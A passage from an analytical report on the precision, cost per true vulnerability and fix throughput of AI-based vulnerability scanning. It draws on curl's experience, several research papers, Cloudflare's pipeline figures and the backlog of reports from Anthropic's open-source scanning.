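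Anthropic applies the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and projects nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. If the rate for the remaining findings were half as high, the total would be about 2,500. Neither estimate includes the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low.

Some evidence suggests that early samples looked better than later ones. In April, experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. By May, only 69% of the real findings that the model had rated high or critical were still in that range after review. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the April sample may have contained a different mix of severities, but a drop would be expected if the clearest cases were reviewed first.

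### curl, a heavily searched codebase

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, whose 176,000 lines of C run on billions of devices. Before anyone tried Mythos Preview on it, three other AI tools had searched the code over eight to ten months. Their reports had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. As a result, curl probably had far fewer vulnerabilities per line left for AI to find than most software.

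In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) describes a report that the curl team received from someone with access to Mythos, who had run the scan. It listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed", which meant that the model had reread the source code to check them. After several hours of work, the curl security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives that described behaviour already covered in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed other bugs that it didn't present as vulnerabilities. There were roughly twenty bugs in total, with barely any false positives among them.

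One of the five findings was true, which fits the prediction that precision falls in well-searched code. But with so few findings, the true precision could be anywhere from about 1% to 70%. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mainly marketing, because it had not found more advanced flaws than earlier tools had. Epoch AI instead concludes that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found.

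Neither reading means that curl was nearly free of vulnerabilities. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced that the October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including one serious enough to bring the release forward. Unless most of these were in new code, the May scan had missed many. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

That month, curl received a much larger batch from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects. The email claimed 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and the rest low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

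| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong way round | 1 |

The last of these recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Even so, 41 of the 45 findings (91%) pointed to a real problem in the code, though only 11% pointed to a vulnerability.

The 91% nearly matches the share that Anthropic's checkers judged valid in May, although the standards may differ. Most of the gap between 91% and 11% depends on how a project distinguishes bugs from vulnerabilities. The curl team had recently raised its requirements and now treats flaws that only matter in very unlikely circumstances as ordinary bugs. Earlier in the year, about 43% of the vulnerability reports it received were ordinary bugs, compared with 80% in this batch. Stenberg thinks the scanner's reports are good but that it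 classifies bugs as vulnerabilities far too often.

### Two agents on the same projects

Low density and a strict maintainer can lower any tool's precision, so a fair comparison needs several tools on the same code. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran two general coding agents, five specialised AI tools and four conventional scanners on 24 active projects or parts of projects, including pieces of the Linux kernel. Each tool searched for particular types of flaw. The researchers also tested the tools on 265 known vulnerabilities. The two general agents compare as follows:

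| | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings on active projects | 44 | 131 |
| False warnings | 9 (20%) | 103 (79%) |
| True warnings | 35 | 28 |
| Model fees per warning | $2.93 | $1.77 |
| Model fees per true warning | about $3.70 | about $8.30 |
| Known vulnerabilities found | 165 of 265 (62%) | 192 of 265 (72%) |

The cost per true warning is the cost per warning divided by precision. Claude Code costs 40% less per warning but more than twice as much per true warning. These fees exclude the time people spend checking warnings, and including it would widen the gap. But Claude Code found more of the known vulnerabilities, so a defender who wants high coverage might still prefer it.

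Codex also labelled the warnings, including its own. People checked 621 of the labels and agreed with 94%. They checked up to five true and five false warnings per tool on each project. Codex never raised more than six warnings on one project, so the sample probably included nearly all of Codex's warnings, which makes a large bias in its favour less likely.

Codex did more work before reporting than Claude Code, making about 32 tool calls per warning compared with about 21. In one case, Claude Code reported that a Linux function failed to release memory when it stopped early. The function that calls it releases the memory, but the agent hadn't followed the code that far. Li and colleagues attributed 15% of all the false warnings in the study to missing context of this kind, and another 63% to treating a harmless line as dangerous.

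The other tools did worse. With the specialised AI tool RepoAudit, 93% of warnings were false when it used an older model and 95% when it used GPT-5.4, so a better model didn't make up for the tool's rigid procedure. The conventional scanner CodeQL produced 6,345 warnings on the multimedia project gpac. Of these, 4,827 arose because gpac's programmers don't check for an empty result from certain functions that, by convention, never return one. When many false alarms share one cause like this, the formula still gives the correct average, but a person who recognises the pattern can dismiss thousands of warnings at once.

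### What AI filters throw away

Many teams now use an AI model to filter findings before a person sees them. The second check in the example codebase was such a filter, with invented error rates. Several studies have measured the error rates of real filters, mostly on warnings from conventional scanners.

In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested ways to filter out scanners' false alarms, using 2,740 small Java programs, about half of them vulnerable. At least one of four scanners raised a false alarm on 98.3% of the harmless programs. The best filter, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4, reduced this to 6.3%, but it also dismissed 22% of the real vulnerabilities as false alarms.

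The losses varied widely by type of vulnerability. The filter discarded about 1% of the SQL injections, where user input becomes part of a database command. It discarded 85% of the weak hashing cases, where a program uses an outdated method to compute a fingerprint of data. An injection leaves a path through the code that an agent can trace. To recognise a weak hash, an agent must know which methods are still safe and what the program uses them for, and the agent tended to dismiss these warnings as advice on good practice.

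The same agent did better on 50 warnings from recent C and C++ projects. It removed 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly removed only one of 28 true findings. A single prompt to the same model removed only 8 false alarms, even when the researchers supplied the files that the agent had opened. The step-by-step investigation therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount of code the model was given.

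Other combinations of model and scaffold were much riskier. On a sample of warnings from real Java projects, one scaffold running GPT-5 recognised 93% of the false alarms but also discarded two thirds of the true findings. The same scaffold running DeepSeek Chat discarded none of the true findings but recognised only 39% of the false alarms.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested filters on 433 warnings from the Chinese company Tencent, where people need 10 to 20 minutes to check each one. The best filter combined a language model with an analysis of which paths through the program are possible. Depending on the model, it removed 94 to 98% of the false alarms and kept 75 to 88% of the real bugs.

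A filter can avoid most of these losses if the model doesn't make the final decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) presents EVIDENT, a system in which a model builds a small test program for each warning. EVIDENT removed 64% of 160 false alarms and none of 40 real bugs. BugLens and Codex, which let the model decide, removed more false alarms but also discarded 14 and 18 of the real bugs, respectively.

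The example codebase makes these results easier to compare. One pass produces 6 true findings and 49 false ones. If each filter worked as well there as in its own study, the results would be:

| Filter | False alarms removed | True findings discarded | True findings left | False findings left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and Zhang, Java test programs | 94% | 22% | 4.7 | 3.1 | 60% |
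| Xiong and Zhang, recent C and C++ | 95% | 4% | 5.8 | 2.2 | 72% |
| Du and colleagues, four models | 94–98% | 12–25% | 4.5–5.3 | 1.0–2.9 | 64–83% |
| EVIDENT | 64% | 0% | 6.0 | 17.8 | 25% |
| BugLens | 79% | 35% | 3.9 | 10.1 | 28% |
| Codex as a filter | 78% | 45% | 3.3 | 11.0 | 23% |

EVIDENT, BugLens and Codex have nearly the same precision, but EVIDENT keeps all six true findings while Codex loses almost half of them, so precision alone isn't enough to compare these filters. The percentages would change on other code, and only the study that used Java test programs had many true findings to lose. EVIDENT lost none of 40 bugs, which is consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 7%.

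A stricter filter usually loses more true findings. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to AI agents. When an AI judge was given a few lines around each suspicious spot, 60% of the findings it kept were true, and it kept 90.5% of all the true ones. When it was given the whole function, 66.5% of the findings it kept were true, but it kept only 63.5% of all the true ones. The researchers decided neither version could replace manual review and checked every case themselves.

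The same trade-off appears in the related task of sorting alerts about attacks in progress. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model closed about 90% of the false alerts, but also between 21 and 31 of the 59 true ones. Some attacks remained visible through other alerts, but 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the system had detected disappeared from the analysts' queue.

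Repeated searches also give a vulnerability several chances to get past a filter, but this helps only if the filter's errors vary between reports of the same flaw. Suppose each run finds a certain type of flaw with probability 0.3, and the filter discards 85% of the true findings of that type. Without the filter, ten runs would find 97% of these flaws. With the filter, about 37% would be found and kept if its errors are independent across reports, but only about 15% if it always gives the same result for the same flaw.

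Xiong and Zhang therefore advise against letting a filter delete warnings automatically. A defender can instead use the filter's verdicts to decide which findings to check first, and can exempt the types of flaw that the filter judges badly. Tencent already guards against the same mistake by developers, requiring a second reviewer to check any warning that a developer marks as false.

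## Cost per true vulnerability

Whether a filter is worth the vulnerabilities it discards depends on what a human check costs. That cost belongs in the price of a search, together with the runs that found nothing:

cost per true vulnerability = (all runs + automatic validation + human checking) / distinct true vulnerabilities

One pass over the example codebase costs $10,000 in runs and finds 6 vulnerabilities, or $1,667 each. It also raises 49 false alarms. If a person spends $100 worth of time on each of the 55 findings, checking adds $5,500, and the cost per true vulnerability rises to $2,583. Checking adds $917 per true vulnerability, which is the price of one check divided by the precision, or $100 / (6/55).

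Adding the second check from the previous section, at $10 per finding, costs $550 and leaves 7.85 findings, which people check for $785. The total is then $11,335 for 5.4 true vulnerabilities, or $2,099 each. Because the second check discards some true findings, it lowers the cost per true vulnerability only if a human check costs more than about $37 per finding.

Published cost figures usually include model fees but not people's time. *SoK*, the study of the AI Cyber Challenge by Cen Zhang, Younggi Park and colleagues, includes a test in which two AI agents tried to repair the planted vulnerabilities. Model fees came to $341. Checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks, which at $50 an hour would cost about $4,000.

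### The lucky run, the average and the next vulnerability

Each run in the example costs $10, so someone who looks only at the run that found a vulnerability can say that it cost $10. The owner paid $1,667 on average. The next vulnerability will cost more than that, because repeated passes find the easy ones first. After five passes, the compute costs in the three cases from the section on repeated runs are:

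| | All at 0.3 | Half at 0.6, half at 0 | Beta(0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in five passes | 16.6 | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Average cost per vulnerability | $3,005 | $5,052 | $4,678 |
| New in the fifth pass | 1.44 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Cost per new vulnerability in the fifth pass | $6,942 | about $65,000 | about $16,800 |

An owner deciding whether to pay for another pass needs the last row. In the half-and-half case, the average after four passes is still only $4,105, but the fifth pass will cost $65,000 per new vulnerability. Human checking makes late passes even more expensive. If each pass raises about 50 false alarms, checking them raises the $6,942 to roughly $10,500.

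The owner can estimate the cost of the next vulnerability without knowing how many remain. If 7 confirmed vulnerabilities each appeared in exactly one of five passes, the Good-Turing formula predicts 7/5 = 1.4 new ones from another $10,000 pass, or about $7,100 each. This cost estimate is slightly low because the yield keeps falling.

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD shows how far apart these costs can be. Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Mythos Preview about 1,000 times for under $20,000 in total. The search produced several dozen findings besides the most critical one, a flaw that lets a remote attacker crash the machine. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but they say this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight".

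If "several dozen" means 36 to 60, the average cost was at most about $330 to $560 per finding. Someone who wanted only a flaw as serious as the best-known one would have had to pay for the whole campaign. The cost of the next finding is unknown but probably above the average, because the agents started with the files most likely to contain bugs. The $20,000 covers the runs but not the professionals Anthropic pays to validate the most severe reports, and Anthropic gives no price for that work.

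Anthropic's similar campaign on the video library FFmpeg took several hundred runs and roughly $10,000. By April 2026, FFmpeg had released fixes for three of the vulnerabilities, and many more were going through disclosure. Counting only those three, the cost is about $3,300 per vulnerability. If the final count is 30, it will fall to about $330.

*Antiproof* (2026), which presents a system for finding vulnerabilities and proving them exploitable, compares its own cost of under $612 with the $20,000 for OpenBSD. The system also reproduced the best-known OpenBSD flaw for $0.46. Like the $50, this is a price in hindsight, because Anthropic had already published the flaw.

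### Seven teams searching the same code

DARPA says the AI Cyber Challenge cost about $152 per competition task, and compares this with bug bounties that range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to Carney, a task is any success that could earn points: a proof of a vulnerability, a patch, a correct judgment on a vulnerability report, or a bundle linking these. One vulnerability could therefore count as several tasks for each of seven teams.

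Carney puts total spending at $359,000. The teams found 54 planted and 18 real vulnerabilities, so each distinct vulnerability cost about $5,000. *SoK* counts 25 real vulnerabilities, which lowers the cost to about $4,500 each. The spending covered patches as well as discovery.

The $152 is hard to reconcile with the total. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes. But each proof earned at least one point, each patch at least three and each judgment at least half a point, so the published scores allow at most about 690 successful submissions, which would have cost at least $520 each. DARPA may have counted only the $82,000 spent on language models, which would imply about 540 successes. It may also have counted duplicates, since one team's system generated over 1,200 proofs of a single vulnerability before it crashed.

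One team alone spent much less per vulnerability than the whole field. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 and found 28 vulnerabilities, or about $1,400 each. The winner, Team Atlanta, spent $103,300 and found 43, or about $2,400 each. The six teams other than Team Atlanta together spent about $250,000 and added at most 36 vulnerabilities that it had missed, at roughly $7,000 or more each. Much of their money went on finding the same flaws again. The competition required this duplication, but the owner of a codebase would try to avoid it.

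More than three quarters of the spending was on cloud computers, where the teams ran fuzzers alongside their AI agents. In the researchers' own test, plain fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities in 8,906 processor-hours. At 5 cents per processor-hour, this would cost about $13 per vulnerability found. However, the researchers fuzzed only entry points that led to a planted vulnerability, and the teams did not know which those were.

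These figures exclude development costs. Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system during the year before the final. Together, these awards come to almost $200,000 for each of the 72 vulnerabilities, though that share shrinks each time someone reuses the systems, which are now open source.

### Paying for runs on empty targets

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money under fixed rules. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-Bench from contracts that attackers had exploited. They also searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known vulnerabilities. Running GPT-5 once on each contract cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 per run. The agent found two new vulnerabilities, at $1,738 each. Checking was almost free, because an exploit counted only if it increased the agent's balance in a simulated copy of the blockchain.

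Benchmark successes on this kind of target are far cheaper than finding new vulnerabilities. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on contracts from real attacks. The top agent cost $2.39 per case, and the best exploitation score was 43.7%. If that score is the agent's success rate, each success cost about $5.50. The search for new vulnerabilities cost over 300 times as much per success, although each run cost half as much. Most of the gap comes from vulnerabilities being denser in the benchmark, where roughly one run in two or three succeeded, compared with about one in 1,400 in the search.

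With only two successes, the $1,738 is very uncertain. True averages from about $480 to $14,000 are consistent with the result.

Cheap filters had already removed most of the possible targets. Developers put 9.4 million contracts on this blockchain in the six months the study covered. Xiao and colleagues kept those that implemented a standard type of token, had traded in September, had published their source code and had at least $1,000 available on exchanges. At $1.22 per run, searching all 9.4 million would have cost about $11.5 million. The filters selected contracts worth attacking but did little to identify which were likely to be vulnerable. Xiao and colleagues expect that filtering for likely vulnerability would reduce the cost further.

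They also expect savings from more efficient models. Over four generations of Claude, the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 66% or 70%, depending on which of their two figures is right. But this drop applies only to successful runs. At the average price per run, the two successful runs account for about $2.44 of the $3,476, so a large saving has to come from making the other 2,847 runs cheaper or avoiding them.

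The two exploits would have earned $3,694, for an average profit of $109 per exploit after the cost of the search. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

### What goes into the denominator

*Revelio* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) reports a cost of about $16 per vulnerability. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, reads every source file and lists suspected memory errors. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tries to construct crashing inputs for the highest-ranked ones, and a memory-error detector confirms the results.

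Hou and colleagues ran this system on seven open-source projects that had been through five to eight years of continuous fuzzing. It found 19 vulnerabilities for $300. Reading the files cost $84.50, and confirmation cost $215.50. The cost ranged from about $6 per vulnerability in the image library libheif, where the system found five, to $51 in the network program DNSMasq, where it found one.

The same $300 supports several different unit costs:

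| What counts | Number | Cost each |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities plus 16 null-pointer bugs that the researchers left out | 35 | $9 |
| Vulnerabilities they reported | 19 | $16 |
| Vulnerabilities that maintainers fixed within about two weeks | 10 | $30 |
| Vulnerabilities with a public CVE number, assigned or requested | 7 | $43 |
| Vulnerabilities rated critical | 2 | $150 |

A null-pointer bug makes a program use an address that points to nothing, which usually just crashes it. Hou and colleagues reported these as ordinary bugs because most have little effect on security. But the best-known OpenBSD flaw is a serious null-pointer bug, so the type of crash isn't enough to decide which bugs to count as true vulnerabilities when calculating the cost of each.

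The team's earlier blog post, also titled *Revelio*, gives the same $300 and 19 findings, but for nine projects. It describes 14 of the findings as confirmed security issues, which would put the cost at about $21 per confirmed issue. Its costs per project also differ from the paper's, so the two accounts probably describe different sets of runs.

A low average can also come from a search that finds only the easy vulnerabilities. Hou and colleagues compared four agents on 100 CyberGym projects, telling each agent which file contained the known vulnerability:

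| Agent | Vulnerabilities found | Model fees | Cost per vulnerability | Known vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorcar | 31 | $194 | $6.27 | 31% |
| Codex | 39 | $349 | $8.96 | 39% |
| Claude Code | 55 | $891 | $16.20 | 53% |
| Revelio | 175 | $1,593 | $9.10 | 69% |

Sorcar, a general coding agent, has the lowest cost per vulnerability. Revelio spent about $1,400 more and found 144 more vulnerabilities, so the additional ones cost under $10 each, which almost any defender would pay. *Antaeus* (2026), on logic flaws, reports a similar pattern. Its system cost about $27 per vulnerability, compared with $58 for a general agent. A simpler method that examined functions separately was the cheapest per run but found only 9 of 35 vulnerabilities.

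### What makes a run expensive

The cost of a run depends heavily on the scaffold. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, gave four agents the same ten CyberGym tasks. The agents knew the entry point into each vulnerable program but received no description of the flaw, and any crash counted as a success. Three of the agents, including OpenCode and EnIGMA, used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. OpenCode solved all ten tasks for $8.58, or $0.86 per success. EnIGMA, with an added tool for navigating code, solved two for $58.22, or $29 per success, which is 34 times as much.

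Across 200 runs, the agents used 777 million tokens. Locating and understanding code took 43% of them, and working out how a flaw might be triggered took another 17%. A third of the runs failed, and in those runs working out the trigger was a more common obstacle than locating and understanding code.

Lu and colleagues also tested four add-ons meant to make agents more efficient. The agent succeeded both with and without the add-on, and cost less with it, in only 39 of 160 comparisons. AgentDiet, which removes outdated material from an agent's history, reduced Codex's total bill by 26%. But it raised the cost by 10% on the seven tasks that Codex solved both with and without it, so all the savings came from the other three tasks. AgentDiet could still be worthwhile for a search in which most runs fail.

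Enforcing the order of work can help more than describing it in a prompt. Using Sonnet 4.6 in both cases, Hou and colleagues found 6 vulnerabilities at $16.74 each with a plain prompt and 14 at $8.43 each with the full Revelio scaffold. Total costs were similar, at about $100 and $118.

Cost also depends on the target, so a price per run from one program can be badly wrong for another. *OpenAnt* (2026) reports spending $1,461 to scan eight projects, from $6.37 for the sample shop eShopOnWeb to $442.66 for the encryption library OpenSSL. Working out which code an attacker could reach accounted for 73% of the total. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test on mobile apps, the average cost per attempt ranged from about $7 to $66, depending on the app and the agent. On the Home Assistant app, one agent with GPT-5.5 averaged $65.80 per attempt, while Claude Code with Opus 5 averaged $7.68.

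### When checking costs more than searching

The lowest published figure comes from a study of Node.js packages, which are reusable JavaScript components. In *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*, Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026) built a system around the small model GPT-5-mini. The system looks for places where outside input can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a system command. The average cost was $0.089 per package and $0.050 per valid exploit. The cost per exploit is lower because the system often produced several exploits for one package.

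Most of the packages in this study had known vulnerable code. For a more realistic test, Ni and colleagues collected 17,151 packages published in December 2025, used text patterns to pick out suspicious ones, and sampled 260 of the suspicious packages. The system produced exploits that passed the automatic check for 84 packages, but manual inspection confirmed exploits for only 36. At $0.089 per package, the scan cost about $23, or $0.64 per confirmed vulnerable package.

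If inspecting each of the 84 packages took $100 worth of time, checking would add $8,400, or $233 per vulnerable package. Human work would then make up more than 99% of the total cost, so a cheaper model would barely reduce it.

The automatic check looked for a side effect, such as the contents of a prepared file appearing in the output. Some exploits produced it by rigging a built-in function, or by calling test code that an outside attacker could not reach. On the public benchmarks, 433 of 490 exploited packages (88%) passed inspection, compared with 43% of the new packages. Ni and colleagues applied a strict standard and think some of the rejected cases may be real vulnerabilities. Still, a defender who expected the benchmarks' 88% precision on new packages would badly underestimate the checking work.

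### Why the figures differ by orders of magnitude

The campaigns described so far give costs from a few cents to thousands of dollars:

| Source | What was searched | What counts as one | Cost each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Small packages, most with known flaws | Valid exploit | $0.05 |
| Lu and colleagues | Vulnerable programs with the entry point given | Task with any crash | $0.86–$29 |
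| Huang and colleagues | Contracts that attackers had exploited | Successful exploit | about $5.50 |
| *Antiproof* | 50 whole projects | Accepted proof of exploitability | $5.55 |
| Hou and colleagues | Seven whole projects | Manually validated vulnerability | $16 |
| Carlini and colleagues | OpenBSD | Finding | at most about $330–$560 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 2,849 contracts without known flaws | Vulnerable contract | $1,738 |
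| Carney | Competition programs, seven teams | Distinct vulnerability, patches included | about $5,000 |

The highest figure is 100,000 times the lowest because several causes multiply. On smart contracts, going from known vulnerable targets to an open search raised the cost per success about 300-fold. The price of a run varies by a similar factor, from 9 cents for a small package with GPT-5-mini to as much as $20 for an average OpenBSD run. In Hou and colleagues' campaign, the choice of what to count changed the result by a factor of 17. Having seven teams search the same programs also raised the cost to several times what one efficient team paid.

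Costs for whole projects can be low if a cheap model does most of the reading. Another example besides Revelio is the *Antiproof* system, which scanned 136 million lines of code for $2,828. It began with 17,574 candidates, produced evidence of a vulnerability for 1,212, and accepted 510 as exploitable. Several of the 510 may concern the same flaw, which would raise the cost per distinct vulnerability.

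A defender predicting their own costs should start with the cost of searching similar code and add the cost of checking. A short trial on a random sample of the codebase is probably a better guide than any row of the table. A trial on only the highest-ranked files would make the full search look cheaper than it is.

### More spending or a better model?

The number of vulnerabilities found equals the money spent divided by the average cost of each, so more spending can raise it sharply without any improvement in the model. Epoch AI raises this possibility about Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Across 21 organisations, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But the programme came with up to $100 million in model credits, and OpenAI was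 funding a similar effort. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget is unclear.

In the example codebase, one pass by a model with p = 0.3 finds 6 vulnerabilities. A better model with p = 0.6 would find 12 in one pass, at $833 each. If all the vulnerabilities are equally hard, the first model would find 13 in three passes, at $2,283 each. An outsider who saw only that the count had roughly doubled could not tell whether the defender had used a better model or run the old one more times.

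A fairer comparison is Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points, in which Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many crashes as Claude Opus 4.6. Both models made the same number of runs, but the cost per run may differ. If a Mythos run cost more than about 2.3 times as much as an Opus run, Opus would have caused more crashes per dollar. Even then, Opus might not have caught up by making more runs, since it may be unable to find some of the flaws.

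Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview is better at discovery probably mainly because it reports fewer false positives and judges severity better. These improvements would lower the full cost even if the model found no more vulnerabilities per dollar of compute. If each human check costs $100, raising precision from 11% to 69% cuts the checking cost per true vulnerability from $917 to $145.

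## Throughput from scan to fix

A confirmed vulnerability stays in the software until someone fixes it and users install the fix. The process has six stages: scanning the code, confirming the findings, removing duplicates, reporting the rest to the maintainers, fixing the vulnerabilities, and installing the fixes. The slowest stage determines the throughput of the whole process.

Suppose the owner of the example codebase can scan all 1,000 files in a day. Two people together check 20 findings a day, and the developers fix two vulnerabilities a week. One pass then works out as follows:

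| | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.6, fixing twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings to check | 55 | 61 | 61 |
| Days of checking | about 3 | about 3 | about 3 |
| True vulnerabilities found | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Weeks needed to fix them all | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Left in the code after three weeks of fixing | 14 | 14 | 8 |

Doubling the success rate finds twice as many vulnerabilities, but after three weeks of fixing, 14 remain in the code either way. The better model still has some value because the owner can fix the six most serious of the 12 first. Faster fixing alone wouldn't reduce the number remaining either. At p = 0.3, developers working twice as fast would finish in a week and a half, but the other 14 vulnerabilities would remain because nobody had found them.

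The queue becomes a bigger problem when findings keep arriving. A company that scans another codebase like this one every week finds 6 vulnerabilities a week and fixes 2, so after ten weeks it has fixed 20 and has 40 waiting. With p = 0.6, it finds 12 a week, so after ten weeks it has still fixed 20 but has 100 waiting. If developers fix vulnerabilities in the order they were found, a new one waits 50 weeks instead of 20.

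To find the slowest stage, a defender has to measure every stage in the same unit, such as vulnerabilities per week. For example, two people might check 100 findings a week while developers fix two vulnerabilities. At a precision of 11%, those 100 findings contain about 11 vulnerabilities, so checking is faster than fixing. At 2%, they contain only two, so both stages run at the same rate.

### From 20,799 candidates to 7,245 bugs

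Cloudflare published counts for most of these stages in June 2026. Its scanner had searched 128 repositories by then, and a second system, running on a different model, collected and sorted the results:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the scanner | 20,799 |
| Left after validation | 12,057 |
| Total after adding another scanner's findings | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
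| Set aside as low-risk or filed against the wrong repository | 1,154 |
| Left for engineers to act on | 7,245 |

The first step removed 8,742 candidates, but not all of them were false. Some were duplicates within the scanner's output, some needed a person to reproduce them, and Cloudflare sent others elsewhere. The 58% that remained therefore doesn't measure the scanner's precision.

The last row counts work for engineers, not vulnerabilities fixed. Cloudflare says its teams are working through the reports but doesn't say how many they have finished. It also gives typical timings for one pass over a repository of about 30,000 lines:

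| Step | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scan and first validation | 3–4 hours | 100 findings |
| Remove duplicates and judge the rest | Up to 3 hours | 80 distinct bugs |
| Draft and test patches | 5 minutes per bug, or almost 7 hours | Proposed fixes |
| Review and release the urgent fixes | 5 days | About 10 bugs |
| Release the others | 15–20 days | About 70 bugs |

The first three steps are automatic and take about 14 hours in total, or 3 to 4% of the time until the last fix is in use. An instant scanner would shorten that time by only a few hours.

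Cloudflare has already automated much of the fixing. Every confirmed finding comes with a proposed patch and a test that demonstrates the bug. An agent adapts the patch to the repository's style and runs the test, which has to fail before the patch and pass after it. If the test still fails after the patch, the system blocks the change. A person must approve every patch, because a model can break an unrelated feature while fixing a security bug. Cloudflare also spreads out the releases, since 80 changes at once could disrupt its service. Hiring more reviewers would therefore remove only part of the delay.

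### Why duplicates multiply

In Cloudflare's typical single pass, 80 of 100 findings remain after sorting. Over the scanner's lifetime, about 65% of the candidates have dropped out. Repeated searching explains much of the difference. Each pass over the example codebase produces 6 true findings on average, but fewer and fewer of them are new. If nobody fixes anything between passes, the share of true findings that repeat an earlier one grows like this:

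| Passes | True findings in total | Repeats, all at 0.3 | Repeats, half at 0.6 and half at 0 | Repeats, Beta(0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 12 | 15% | 30% | 33% |
| 5 | 30 | 45% | 67% | 64% |
| 10 | 60 | 68% | 83% | 79% |

A better model reaches this point sooner. If it finds each vulnerability with probability 0.6 on each pass, five passes produce 60 true findings, and 67% of them are repeats.

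A single pass can also produce duplicates, for example when agents looking for different types of attack report the same flaw. Another team may already have a ticket for the same bug, so Cloudflare's system also checks existing tickets.

Recognising duplicates takes a lot of work, because two reports can describe the same flaw in different words. Checking every pair of the 13,841 findings would take about 96 million comparisons, far too many for a language model. Cloudflare therefore uses ordinary software to index the files, functions and unusual words in each finding. An agent then compares each finding only with the few that look similar and checks whether one fix would close them all.

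A duplicate takes very little time to handle if software removes it before anyone reads it, but one that reaches a maintainer can take as long to investigate as a new vulnerability.

### Scanning other people's code

Cloudflare's engineers can change their own software, but when Anthropic scans open-source projects, it has to report what it finds to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. As of its May update, Anthropic had reported 530 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity from the 23,019 candidates, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities of that severity.

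Counts for all severities come from a public dashboard. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserves the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | +91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +3 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18 |

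At the average rate since May, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 reports, even if no more arrived. This is only a rough estimate, because many of the reports are recent, some are probably false alarms, and maintainers will decide not to fix others. But the number of reports waiting has tripled in a little over five months.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches:

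1. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before the finder publishes the details.
2. Some maintainers fix a vulnerability without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some patches.
3. The maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

By November, the May reports were all more than 160 days old, so the first reason no longer applied to them. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 reports, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. The share could be somewhat higher if Anthropic has since merged some reports as duplicates. The third reason now looks the most important.

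Anthropic also said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious vulnerability. That average probably includes only the vulnerabilities they had already patched, which would leave out the slow cases.

A second queue forms inside Anthropic. Outside security firms have to reproduce a finding and write a report before it goes to a maintainer. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through this route. Some of the other confirmed findings were already known, and Anthropic says many are waiting because of limited capacity. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), from early October, reports over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. In about a month, then, the scans added almost 9,000 candidates, while the firms reviewed only a few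 hundred more.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends reports to projects that sign up, without a human reviewing them first. This removes Anthropic's queue but leaves the checking to the maintainers, who also write the fixes. Projects with spare capacity get their reports sooner, but in projects without it, time spent on false alarms is taken from writing fixes, the slowest stage. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page therefore says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious vulnerabilities. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone out without an independent check, including those sent before the service existed.

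### VulnCheck's count

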